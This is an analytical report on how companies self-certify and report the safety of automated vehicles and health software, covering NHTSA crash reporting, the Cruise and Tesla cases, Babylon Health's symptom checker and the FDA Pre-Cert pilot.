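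Congress has considered two federal versions. The SELF DRIVE Act would require makers of automated driving systems to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*). The draft that a House committee discussed in January 2026 would let makers self-certify their safety cases, according to a legal analysis cited by Smart Cities Dive. Brooks (2026) objected in testimony to the committee that the draft would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". A subcommittee forwarded the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February (Congress Docket, 2026), but by mid-June the full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement.

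The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers trucks and other commercial vehicles and has much broader support. A House committee approved it 62–2 in May, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026). Their title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, is premature, because the full House had not taken up the bill when they wrote in June. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not enact them before its term ends in January 2027.

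The truck bill would set a safety threshold, which the self-assessments always lacked. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring makers to show that their vehicles perform at least as safely as human-driven ones. That will be difficult to measure. IIHS told Axios that about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported, as do a third of those causing injury, so a maker could pass or fail depending on how regulators correct for the missing crashes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was also developing requirements for how automated vehicles in general behave on the road. These could give makers a driving standard to certify against, depending on how NHTSA writes them.

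## Crash reports to the US road safety regulator: Tesla and Cruise

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles in the United States to report certain crashes, whether or not they publish a voluntary self-assessment. Before then, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency had few ways of learning about such crashes quickly, and the information it received varied by manufacturer.

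### What companies have to report

NHTSA served the order on 108 companies in 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026 the order named 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators, truck developers and suppliers of chips and software. It covers automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), including prototypes with a test driver on board, and Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a human must supervise constantly.

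Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash can be reportable if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. For a Level 2 car, someone must also have died or gone to hospital, an airbag must have deployed, or a vehicle must have struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an automated driving system, crashes also count if any vehicle needed towing, as do many lesser crashes that only damage property.

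The definitions leave companies much less room for interpretation than California's old disengagement rule did. A car counts as involved in a crash if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision, even if the car itself touched nothing. A company has "notice" of a crash once it learns of the alleged facts from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified them.

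Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash and had to file an update on the tenth day. Since June 2025 they have had five days for serious crashes and until the 15th of the following month for lesser ones. They no longer have to file updates when they have nothing new to add, or monthly reports when they have had no crashes. Property damage of up to $1,000 now makes a crash reportable only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) objected that the new rules dropped some reports and did little about under-reporting.

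The amended order runs for three years, until April 2028. In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to renew its approval of the paperwork for another three years. The agency had received 14 comments, most of them supportive but asking for changes, and decided to keep the order unchanged. It expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking roughly two hours. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

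### Counts without miles

The order does not require companies to report mileage or fleet size, and a count of crashes alone is a poor guide to safety. If a company's vehicles drive M million miles and crash c times per million miles, and the company learns of and reports a share d of those crashes, NHTSA receives R = M × c × d reports. Safety depends on c, which NHTSA cannot calculate from R alone. A company that files 100 reports might have had 100 crashes in 50 million miles, or 2 per million. It might also have had 200 crashes in 20 million miles, or 10 per million, and learned of only half of them.

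The share d probably varies widely between companies. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and can read their logs. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private drivers, and a carmaker whose vehicles send back little data may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them.

In 2026, NHTSA declined to require companies to report mileage. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects and said it could request mileage when it investigates a company. It also declined to require independent verification, which it said would delay reports. It noted that it checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes missing from the data. This is a reasonable way to look for defects, because a handful of similar crashes can justify an investigation even when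 the crash rate is unknown. NHTSA's concern about the burden of reporting mileage is less persuasive for robotaxi companies, which must know how far their own cars have driven.

### The San Francisco crash

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise later explained that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

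Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services in the state (Cruise, 2024). The investigators interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but did not interview any regulators.

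Cruise's staff did not know about the dragging when they began contacting officials that night. An engineer described it in an internal message at 3:45 a.m., and 109 people attended two early-morning meetings where it was discussed. Cruise then spent the day briefing officials.

| Audience | What Cruise told them on 3 October | When they got a fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Played a video that cut out; did not mention the dragging | Full video that afternoon; written descriptions in the recall report of 2 November and the updated crash report of 3 November |
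| California DMV | Played a video, though the two sides dispute how much of it; did not mention the dragging | Full video on 13 October |
| CPUC | Described the crash by phone without the dragging | Full video on 19 October, with a written answer that still left out the dragging |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | Played the full video several times and answered questions about the second movement | Same meeting |
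| Journalists | Showed a clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman | Cruise's blog post of 24 October |

The Cruise team preparing for the NHTSA meeting had identified the dragging as the "Biggest issue candidly" and drafted an answer in case someone asked about it. During the meeting, the presenter's internet connection kept interrupting the video. At least two participants said he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. No one from NHTSA or Cruise raised the second movement.

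Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later it filed the one-day crash report that the order then required, but the narrative stopped before the dragging. In its ten-day report, Cruise said there were no updates. The form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so the dragging clearly belonged in the narrative.

Cruise did not send the DMV a written crash narrative on the DMV's own form, because it had concluded that the form applied only to vehicles on a testing permit and this car was operating on a commercial deployment permit. The DMV, the state's main regulator of driverless cars, therefore depended on the meeting. Most of the Cruise staff who attended said they had played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV that they had not. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The CPUC call was also disputed. The Cruise employee recalled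 offering to show the video, but the CPUC analyst swore that the employee had made no such offer.

The omission came to light because people outside Cruise noticed the dragging. City officials saw it at the one briefing where the video is known to have played properly, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician, after Cruise had decided not to answer its reporter's questions. The DMV wrote that it had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. NHTSA's staff saw the dragging in the video Cruise had uploaded.

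### Why Cruise said so little

Early news reports had wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the initial collision. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders became "fixated" on correcting the error. Employees said the chief executive had wanted a four-second clip showing only the Nissan's impact, but the investigators found no indication that regulators saw it.

Cruise's staff also planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. This depended on regulators seeing the whole recording and knowing what to ask. The plan had some basis, since two employees who first saw the full video at the city briefing noticed the second movement immediately. But after the connection failed, staff had good reason to think that NHTSA had missed the most important part.

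The written reports are harder to excuse. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first one. Cruise's policy required approval from a deputy general counsel, who had attended the NHTSA preparation meeting that morning, but nobody discussed whether to include the dragging. The paralegal then filed the ten-day report without review by a lawyer. Some staff later argued that the order required Cruise only to tell NHTSA that a crash had occurred. The employee who had set up the reporting system, who was on holiday at the time, thought the report should have included the dragging.

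Cruise's reporting was close to box-ticking, because it filed its reports on time but left out the dragging, a central fact that the form asked for. Cruise probably had no coordinated plan to hide the dragging from NHTSA, since the agency had the full video before it received the first written report. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm also recorded second-hand accounts of a Cruise employee saying after the DMV meeting that they were lucky the regulators had not noticed.

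Ten months later Cruise admitted to more serious conduct, accepting a criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission does not strictly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding, because Cruise's summary of that finding referred only to the oral briefings. The admission deserves more weight than the finding of a firm that Cruise was paying, although companies sometimes accept charges in a settlement that they might have contested at trial.

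### What the omission cost

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour after the impact and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise then paused driverless operations in all its markets and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It cut 24% of its workforce in December, and its chief executive and several other senior people left.

The fines were small by comparison. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA in September 2024 and $500,000 in the criminal case that November. The CPUC fined it another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the criminal settlement was a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on a charge while the company keeps to agreed terms.

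NHTSA's *Consent Order* does not explain how the agency arrived at $1.5 million. The fine is far below the legal maximum for a related series of violations, which is now about $139 million. But penalties accrue daily, and Cruise corrected its two incomplete reports after about 31 and 23 days. At the current daily rate, the penalties for those days total roughly $1.5 million. If NHTSA calculated the fine this way, it based the amount on how long the reports stayed incomplete and added nothing for the seriousness of the missing fact.

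Cruise also reviewed all its earlier reports under the order and added missing details about the crash or the software's role to four of them. These four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries, so the October omission was the worst.

Under the settlement, Cruise had to report regularly to NHTSA on its mileage in each zip code, its software updates, its known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. NHTSA has declined to require mileage data from every company, but it obtained the data from Cruise as part of a penalty.

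### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA's main concern with Tesla has been the timing of its crash reports. The agency opened an audit, AQ25002, after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which NHTSA sent that October, lists more than 100 potentially late reports and asks Tesla to account for each one.

Tesla said the cause was a fault in its data collection. NHTSA's questions indicate at least two possible problems. Communication modules in some vehicles may have failed to send crash data, and some of the data sources Tesla used to find reportable crashes had not been identifying them as intended. Tesla had begun reviewing the older data, and NHTSA asked whether it had finished.

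The difference between these faults matters because the deadline runs from the day a company receives notice, not the day of the crash. If a damaged car never transmitted anything, Tesla may not have had notice until someone complained. If the data reached Tesla but its software failed to flag the crash, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had notice when the data arrived, since the order counts information from any internal source in any form. A rule based on notice also gives companies little reason to build good detection systems, because they don't have to report crashes they don't know about.

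A data fault would not explain every gap in Tesla's reporting. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which The Independent had covered in September 2025. According to the newspaper's headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver. The order requires a company to report a crash if the alleged facts meet the criteria, even if the company disputes them. Tesla may have had a good reason for not reporting the crash, for example that nobody had alleged that the system was on within 30 seconds of it.

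NHTSA gave Tesla until 21 November 2025 to reply. The agency had made no finding when it sent the questions, so the reasons for the late reports come from Tesla's own account, though the dates of the reports are on record.

A separate investigation, PE24031, produced more evidence about what Tesla could detect. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crash reports filed under the order suggested that FSD had trouble in sun glare, fog and similar conditions. In this case the reports provided the early warning that the agency describes as their role. The investigation eventually covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 2.4 million vehicles.

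When NHTSA closed this first phase in March 2026, it wrote that FSD had failed to detect poor visibility or had warned drivers too late. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), Tesla had described limits in its internal data and labelling that prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged. The agency believed this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall.

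Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to its visibility detection the next day. Tesla itself concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Late reporting can therefore also mean that work on a fix starts late, although Tesla's engineers may have known of the crash before the company reported it.

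The public sees less of Tesla's reports than NHTSA does. Companies may ask the agency to treat three fields as confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative. In a letter published by Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal stated that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts such details. They also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details". That phrase overstates the problem, because the public files still give the month, the vehicle model, the type of road and what the car hit. But the narrative is where a reader would learn what the software did, and outsiders can't compare a redacted narrative with a police report or a witness's account.

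### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla has told investors and the public that FSD is much safer than human driving. Its chief financial officer reportedly called it "10x safer", and Elon Musk displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". The senators' letter, which draws largely on a Reuters investigation from May 2026, makes several objections to the calculations behind such claims.

The most serious problem is that Tesla compared crashes in its own fleet in which an airbag deployed with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many crashes that disable a car do not set off its airbags, so the human figure included milder crashes that the Tesla figure left out. To use invented numbers, suppose human drivers have 2 tow-away crashes per million miles, and airbags deploy in half of them. A car with 0.3 airbag crashes per million miles would appear to crash 85% less often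 than human drivers. Compared with the human rate of 1 airbag crash per million miles, the reduction is 70%. That would still be a large advantage, but the car's crash rate relative to human drivers would be twice what the headline implied. The real effect depends on how many tow-away crashes involve an airbag. According to the letter, federal data on airbag crashes were available, so Tesla could have avoided the problem.

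Another objection is that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes over, struggles to regain control and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's statistics would not count it as an FSD crash, but NHTSA would want a report if the crash was serious enough.

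Neither window is obviously correct. At 65 mph a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30, and a driver who took control half a mile before a crash may have caused it alone. NHTSA defends its longer window on the grounds that it allows for the handover and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. That suits an agency that wants to see every suspicious crash. Five seconds is defensible for a published crash rate, but Tesla could publish the rate under both windows so readers can see whether the choice matters.

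The comparison has other weaknesses. Tesla's cars are newer than the average American car, and newer cars of many brands have features that prevent crashes or make them less severe. Tesla also relies on data that its cars transmit automatically, which may be missing when a crash destroys the transmitter. Because a human supervises FSD, the statistics describe a driver and software working together and cannot show how safely the software would drive alone.

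In Tesla's defense, the company discloses in its safety report that poor mobile coverage and damaged equipment can cause it to miss crashes, and it warns that FSD needs active supervision. It also told NHTSA about the limits in its data. The five-second window does include cases where the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. Tesla's cars may well send back more data than many competitors' cars, in which case its large number of reports partly reflects better detection. The objections show that the published comparison probably exaggerates the safety advantage of supervised FSD over ordinary driving, but they don't show that supervised FSD is more dangerous.

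NHTSA does not check such claims. The senators asked whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's figures and requested an answer by 6 July 2026. A month earlier, the agency had said that marketing was outside the scope of the crash-reporting renewal. The federal order therefore requires Tesla to report individual crashes truthfully but does not govern how it totals them in public statements.

### Is openness cheap for Waymo?

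Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, the missing figure needed to calculate a crash rate. Anyone can divide the crashes it reports to NHTSA by the miles on its website. Waymo risks penalties for false statements in those crash reports. Its researchers have also published comparisons with human drivers in peer-reviewed journals. Reviewers can question choices such as the human benchmark, but they do not normally audit a company's logs. Waymo's cars have no driver to take over, so its figures reflect the performance of the automated system itself much more closely than Tesla's do.

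Waymo's figures are flattering, and publishing them helps it win passengers and permits, so their publication does not prove that Waymo is more candid than its competitors. Cruise's behaviour on 3 October 2023 shows that a company can be open about favourable facts without volunteering damaging ones. Cruise told everyone, promptly and accurately, that a human driver had caused the first collision, but the same people did not volunteer that day that Cruise's own car had dragged the victim.

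The completeness of crash data also depends on who operates the cars. Waymo operates its own fleet and can count every mile, whereas a company that sells Level 2 cars to the public may not know about some of their crashes. This reasonably excuses many carmakers' incomplete data, but it is a weak excuse for a company that uses the same data to publish a precise comparison.

Publishing safety data that does a company little harm today can still hurt it later, if its results get worse. Waymo has published its mileage for years, so it would find it hard to stop after a bad quarter without people noticing. Its disclosures also make it more informative when other robotaxi companies publish nothing, because a company with equally good figures would have strong reason to publish them. Not publishing is therefore some evidence that a company's cars are less safe, unless its fleet is too small for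 its crash rate to mean much.

Crash rates also leave out some problems that robotaxis cause. The senators' letter cites an April 2026 news report in which officials said that five Waymo vehicles had blocked first responders during a shooting. Such an incident can happen without a collision, in which case it would not appear in the crash reports or lower Waymo's published safety record. How readily Waymo reports these incidents would be a better test of its candour than its crash statistics.

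## Health software that its makers placed in the lowest risk class

Under Europe's Medical Devices Directive of 1993, makers of medical software determined the risk class of their own products, and nobody outside the company had to examine a product in the lowest class before sale. Choosing the class themselves was routine and legal, whereas NHTSA objected when Zoox made a comparable decision about which vehicle standards applied to its robotaxi.

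### How a maker chose the class

The European Union's *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* sorted devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. A device's class depended on its "intended purpose", the use its maker described on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. Standalone software could be Class I, IIa or IIb, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *MHRA releases updated guidance on medical device software and apps*. Software intended to "allow direct diagnosis" was generally Class IIa, and software that no stricter rule covered was Class I.

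The maker of an ordinary Class I device compiled a technical file and drew up its own declaration of conformity, as guidance hosted by the European Commission explains. Makers in every class had to evaluate the clinical evidence for their product, but in Classes IIa and IIb a notified body reviewed the technical files, at least for a representative sample of devices. In Britain, a Class I maker also had to register with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), but MedCity News (2021) noted that there was no approval process.

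The choice of class was therefore the most important statement the maker made. A maker that chose too low a class also avoided review by the notified body, the outsider most likely to notice the mistake.

### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health was a London company that ran a large video-based general practice for the National Health Service (NHS). Users of its symptom-checking chatbot entered a main symptom and answered questions, and the chatbot suggested where and how soon to seek care, often with a list of possible conditions. The company's regulatory page, *Babylon Triage Regulatory* (2022), described the chatbot as a Class I device registered with the MHRA. MedCity News called it "approved" as a Class I device, an understandable mistake, but no authority had approved it.

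The software's Class I status depended on the position that it did not diagnose. Under the MHRA's guidance on symptom checkers, *Appendix 1*, software that only directs people to suitable care, such as a doctor or an emergency department, is unlikely to be a medical device. Software that identifies conditions matching a user's symptoms may be a device, normally in Class I. It moves to Class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis, and the MHRA counts a claim that the software can perform as a clinician in diagnostic tasks as allowing this. For products aimed at the public, even an "indicative diagnosis" may be enough to place the software in Class IIa.

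In June 2018, at an event at the Royal College of Physicians, Babylon Health said its AI could diagnose common diseases as well as human doctors, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*. But the company wrote in its manual, *Symptom Checker (‘Triage’)* (2022), that "Triage does not give a medical diagnosis". In *Babylon Triage Product Information* (2022), it promised "trustworthy medical triage advice" and possible causes with "their associated likelihoods", while telling users that none of this was tailored advice. The London Review of Books' *Weighed in the Balances* called the company's distinction between information and advice "legalistic hair-splitting" that its own marketing undermined.

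I think the Class I label was doubtful once Babylon compared its product with doctors, because promotional material counts towards intended purpose. But the label was not clearly unlawful, because the MHRA's wording leaves room for judgement, the 2018 claim was about the company's AI in general, and the agency never publicly ruled that the classification was wrong.

### What Watkins found

David Watkins, a consultant oncologist, tested the chatbot with invented patients and posted the results on Twitter under a pseudonym. MedCity News reported that the chatbot listed gastritis or a sickle cell crisis as the likely explanation for central chest pain in a 67-year-old smoker. Undark described another test, in which the chatbot listed depression or a panic attack for a 59-year-old woman who smoked and had sudden chest pain and nausea. For a man with an identical profile, it also listed serious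 heart problems and recommended going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance.

In its small print, Babylon warned some of these patients, those with severe or crushing chest pain or signs of a stroke, not to use the product. The warning is reasonable, but to follow it, users must recognise an emergency before they consult a tool whose purpose is to tell them how urgent their symptoms are.

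Watkins told Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), that he first raised concerns in 2017. In May 2018, after finding what he considered dangerous flaws, he asked for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators but got no acknowledgement (Pulse's *Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*). He gave his name publicly in February 2020, at a Royal Society of Medicine event. Babylon responded with a press statement of more than 700 words that called him a "troll" and said he had refused to meet the company.

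Babylon said in its statement that Watkins had run 2,400 tests and raised concerns about fewer than 100. A panel of senior clinicians had examined those and found 20 "genuine errors", which the company fixed at once, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot startup Babylon Health attacks physician for ‘2,400 Twitter troll tests’*. Babylon attributed almost all the rest to misrepresentation or to mistakes by Watkins.

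By Babylon's count, there were 20 errors in 2,400 tests, or 0.8%, but more than a fifth of Watkins's complaints were justified. Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary patients, because Watkins concentrated on symptoms that should trigger an urgent referral, along with common illnesses such as colds, and presumably repeated many tests with small changes. The seriousness of the 20 errors matters more than their share. Babylon did not identify them, so outsiders could not tell whether it had fixed a badly worded question or a missed heart attack.

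Babylon also said that people had used its AI millions of times and "not one single patient" had reported harm (Digital Health News' *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as 'troll'* (2020)). This is weak evidence, because a patient who delays treatment after false reassurance may never connect the two, and may not survive to complain. Still, Babylon investigated the complaints and published a count that included its own errors, which is more than a company would do if it cared only about meeting formal requirements. But it was unwilling to treat Watkins, who found the errors, as useful, even though he had done, unpaid, some of the testing that a notified body might have demanded.

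### The regulator's letter

Watkins met the MHRA in October 2020. On 4 December two senior officials, Duncan McPherson and Johan Ordish, wrote to him that his concerns "are all valid and ones that we share", as the Health Service Journal reported the following March (Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’* (2021)). McPherson added that several aspects fell outside the agency's existing remit and that it could not say more about any specific investigation because of confidentiality.

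Lintern's article in The Independent, *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (2021), quoted the letter. It also reported McPherson as saying that Britain had dropped plans for powers under which such software would count as a medical device. The chatbot was already a medical device, so McPherson most likely meant the EU's new rules, which would have put it in a higher class and which Great Britain did not adopt after leaving the EU.

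Babylon answered that it did not believe the MHRA had made any public statement about its product's safety or imposed any penalty. That was probably accurate, but it proves little, because the law restricts what the agency can disclose. When someone requested doctors' correspondence about Babylon, the agency refused, citing a ban on releasing information it had obtained through its work about a business that still exists (MHRA's *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)* (2021)). NHTSA, by contrast, publishes its questions to carmakers while an investigation is open. A patient in Britain could learn that the MHRA had the same concerns as a doctor only because the doctor passed on the letter.

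When the MHRA replied to the information request in May 2021, it had still not published a finding about the chatbot. Babylon's financial troubles, not a safety ruling, ended the business. The company put much of its UK business into administration in August 2023 and sold its UK operations to a division of eMed a month later, according to NHS For Sale's *Babylon Health*.

### How well symptom checkers performed

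Babylon's best-known evidence, the study behind its 2018 claim, compared the chatbot with seven doctors on invented cases. Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, pointed out that GPs had played the patients, and that some of them worked for Babylon and might have known how best to present information to the system. Coiera, Hamish Fraser and David Wong then wrote in The Lancet that the study gave no convincing evidence that the chatbot would beat doctors in any realistic situation, and that the chatbot might do significantly worse. Babylon stood by its results but called the work preliminary.

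An earlier study by Babylon used 102 written cases, 12 clinicians and 17 nurses, and helped to justify an NHS trial. IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*, a university case study, criticises the Babylon study for describing its methods thinly and having no independent authors. It also reports that the NHS ran the app on every reported "serious incident" in the pilot area, and that the app triaged all of them appropriately. The details do not appear to be public.

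Independent tests of symptom checkers have had mixed results. Semigran and colleagues (2015) ran 45 standard cases through 23 checkers, which listed the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time. Their advice on urgency was appropriate in 57% of evaluations overall and in 80% of emergencies, and it was worst for cases in which the patient could safely stay at home. When Fraser and Wong helped Wired UK test several checkers in 2017, Babylon's did worst at identifying common illnesses.

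Gilbert and colleagues (2020) compared eight apps with seven GPs on 200 written cases. The GPs named the right condition among their first three suggestions 82% of the time, Ada's app 71% and Babylon's 32%. Babylon's app offered no suggestion in nearly half the cases, which lowered its score. When it gave urgency advice, that advice was safe in 95% of cases, against 97% for the GPs. Ada's staff led the study, which is a good reason to discount Ada's lead but less clearly a reason to doubt the favourable urgency result for Babylon, a competitor.

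These results partly support Babylon's description of the product as a triage tool, but they are much less consistent with its claim about diagnosis. They also do not show whether Class I was appropriate, since an app can be safe in 95% of written cases and still fail in a case as serious as a heart attack.

### Rule 11 and its long transition

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made Class I much harder to justify. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, so a maker can no longer avoid review by a notified body by arguing that its product only informs a diagnosis. The software is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software, except software that monitors the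 body, stays in Class I.

In its manual of 4 February 2022, Babylon described its symptom checker as CE-marked in Class IIb under the new regulation. On its regulatory page of 23 February, it described the checker as Class I under the old directive. The two documents may cover different versions, and both classifications could have been legally correct. If so, a product two classes above the minimum in the EU was in the lowest class in Britain, where most of the controversy had taken place. British patients could learn very little from the Class I label about what could go wrong.

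Other makers have put similar products in different classes. Ada Health (2022) announced Class IIa certification after the notified body TÜV SÜD audited the company and reviewed its technical documents and clinical evidence. In *Not all AI is created equal. We've got MDR Class IIb certification*, Bushen (2025) announced Class IIb certification for Infermedica's triage and intake tools. The maker remains responsible for choosing the class, as the notified body BSI told manufacturers in its webinar *Cracking the code* (2025). A company has to defend a choice of IIa over IIb to a notified body, but it still does not have to defend a choice of Class I to one.

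The EU began applying the regulation in May 2021. If existing Class I software now needed certification from a notified body, its maker had until 2024 to get it, and the EU later extended that deadline to the end of 2028. The extra time is subject to conditions, including that the maker doesn't significantly change the product's design or purpose. HealthHero, for example, labels one of its products as Class I under the directive and "currently undergoing transition". Britain will accept CE marks under the old directive for Classes I to IIb until 30 June 2028, according to NIHR's *SaMD Guidance Document* (2024). Some software could therefore stay on sale with only its maker's self-certification for more than 11 years after the EU adopted Rule 11.

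The rule may be weaker by then, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation that would let more software fall into lower classes. In Britain, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) supports an MHRA recommendation to treat AI tools in general practice as at least Class II by default. But the MHRA has also decided that software intended solely to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Suppliers previously needed Class I registration to join the NHS's list of such tools, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*.

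### American software that nobody reviews

In the United States, the maker often judges whether its software is a regulated device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded from that category software for general wellness and some software that supports clinicians' decisions. One condition for excluding decision-support software is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A maker that concludes its product is excluded does not have to send the FDA anything, so the agency may not know the product exists.

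The decision-support exclusion covers software for health professionals, not patients. Undark reported in 2019 that the FDA was likely to use "enforcement discretion" for symptom checkers aimed at the public, meaning that it could regulate them but would choose not to. This is a less secure basis for avoiding regulation than the exclusion. Fraser thought the agency had the power to do a lot more.

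In January 2026 the FDA eased enforcement for software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, which allowed more software to be sold without FDA review, but only where one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Separate guidance lets makers treat some wearables that estimate blood pressure without a cuff as wellness products, as long as the output is only for wellness. The same wristband would need FDA review if the maker sold it for managing high blood pressure. As with Babylon's chatbot, how the product is regulated depends on what the maker says it is for, although a worried customer may still use a wellness product for medical purposes.

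### The cost of a higher class

The main objection to Rule 11 is that it sends thousands of modest products to a small number of notified bodies, which become a bottleneck. The EU's repeated extensions are good evidence that this happened. It granted the 2023 extension largely because notified bodies lacked capacity. Infermedica announced its Class IIb certificate more than eight years after the EU adopted the regulation. Small firms with a useful app and little money probably suffer most.

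Because of the transition, existing software generally stayed on sale despite the delays. But the delays discouraged companies from improving it, which may be worse for software than removal from sale. A company that finds a serious weakness in its triage logic may hesitate to redesign it if a significant change would end its right to stay on the market. New competitors get no transition, so an old product with no outside review can end up protected from a better one.

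A certificate also does not show whether the advice is good. The maker pays the notified body that issues it, and companies have recalled AI devices that the FDA had reviewed. Ada and Infermedica both advertised their certificates as proof of safety and quality, but neither announcement included an error rate.

Even so, I would keep outside review for software that tells the public whether to seek urgent care. Watkins found errors just by using the software and applying some ordinary medical knowledge, and a competent reviewer with access to Babylon's files could have found them sooner. The case for outside review is much weaker when a clinician would easily catch the software's mistakes. For products in between, regulators could ask an independent laboratory to run a common set of cases, keep some of them secret so that makers cannot tune their software to the test, and publish the scores.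 This would cost far less than a full audit, but it would not show how well the software works for a frightened person who describes the wrong symptom first.

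## The FDA's trial of certifying companies instead of products

Between 2017 and 2022, the FDA's Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot tested an alternative to reviewing every piece of medical software. The agency would examine a company once, then review its products lightly or not at all and monitor how they performed in use. The pilot covered standalone software, such as diagnostic apps, but not software built into hardware such as infusion pumps. A certified company could have sold its lower-risk products without any product review, which amounted to self-certification for companies that had qualified.

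In January 2019 the FDA published three documents titled *Software Precertification Program*: a working model of the scheme, a test plan and a regulatory framework explaining its legal basis. The agency's main argument was speed. It wrote that hardware makers modify a device every few months to years, while software developers modify a product every few weeks to months. Software developers can also fix a fault quickly once they find it, if the regulator doesn't delay the fix.

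The nine companies in the pilot were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting the same information from ten or more parties.

### How the scheme would have worked

A company would begin with an "excellence appraisal" against five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and "proactive culture", which meant looking for problems and learning from them. The FDA divided these into 12 practical domains, such as risk management and control of software changes. For each domain, the company would describe what it does and supply its own performance indicators, with targets and trends. FDA staff would then spend two to five days with the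 people doing the work, though the agency did not intend the visit as an audit.

The company would have had a lot of control over its own appraisal, because it would have chosen which business unit to put forward and which indicators to use. In one of the FDA's examples, a hypothetical company judges how well it learns from real-world data by how fast it gets software changes to market and by the ratio of positive to negative reactions to new features. The FDA noted that these indicators serve the business goal of getting more people to use the software. The company also tracks critical defects and complaints, but a popular app that gives bad advice could still score very well on the two main indicators.

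A company that passed would receive one of two levels of certification. Level 1 was for companies with good processes but a limited track record, and Level 2 was for those that had also proved they could deliver and maintain products.

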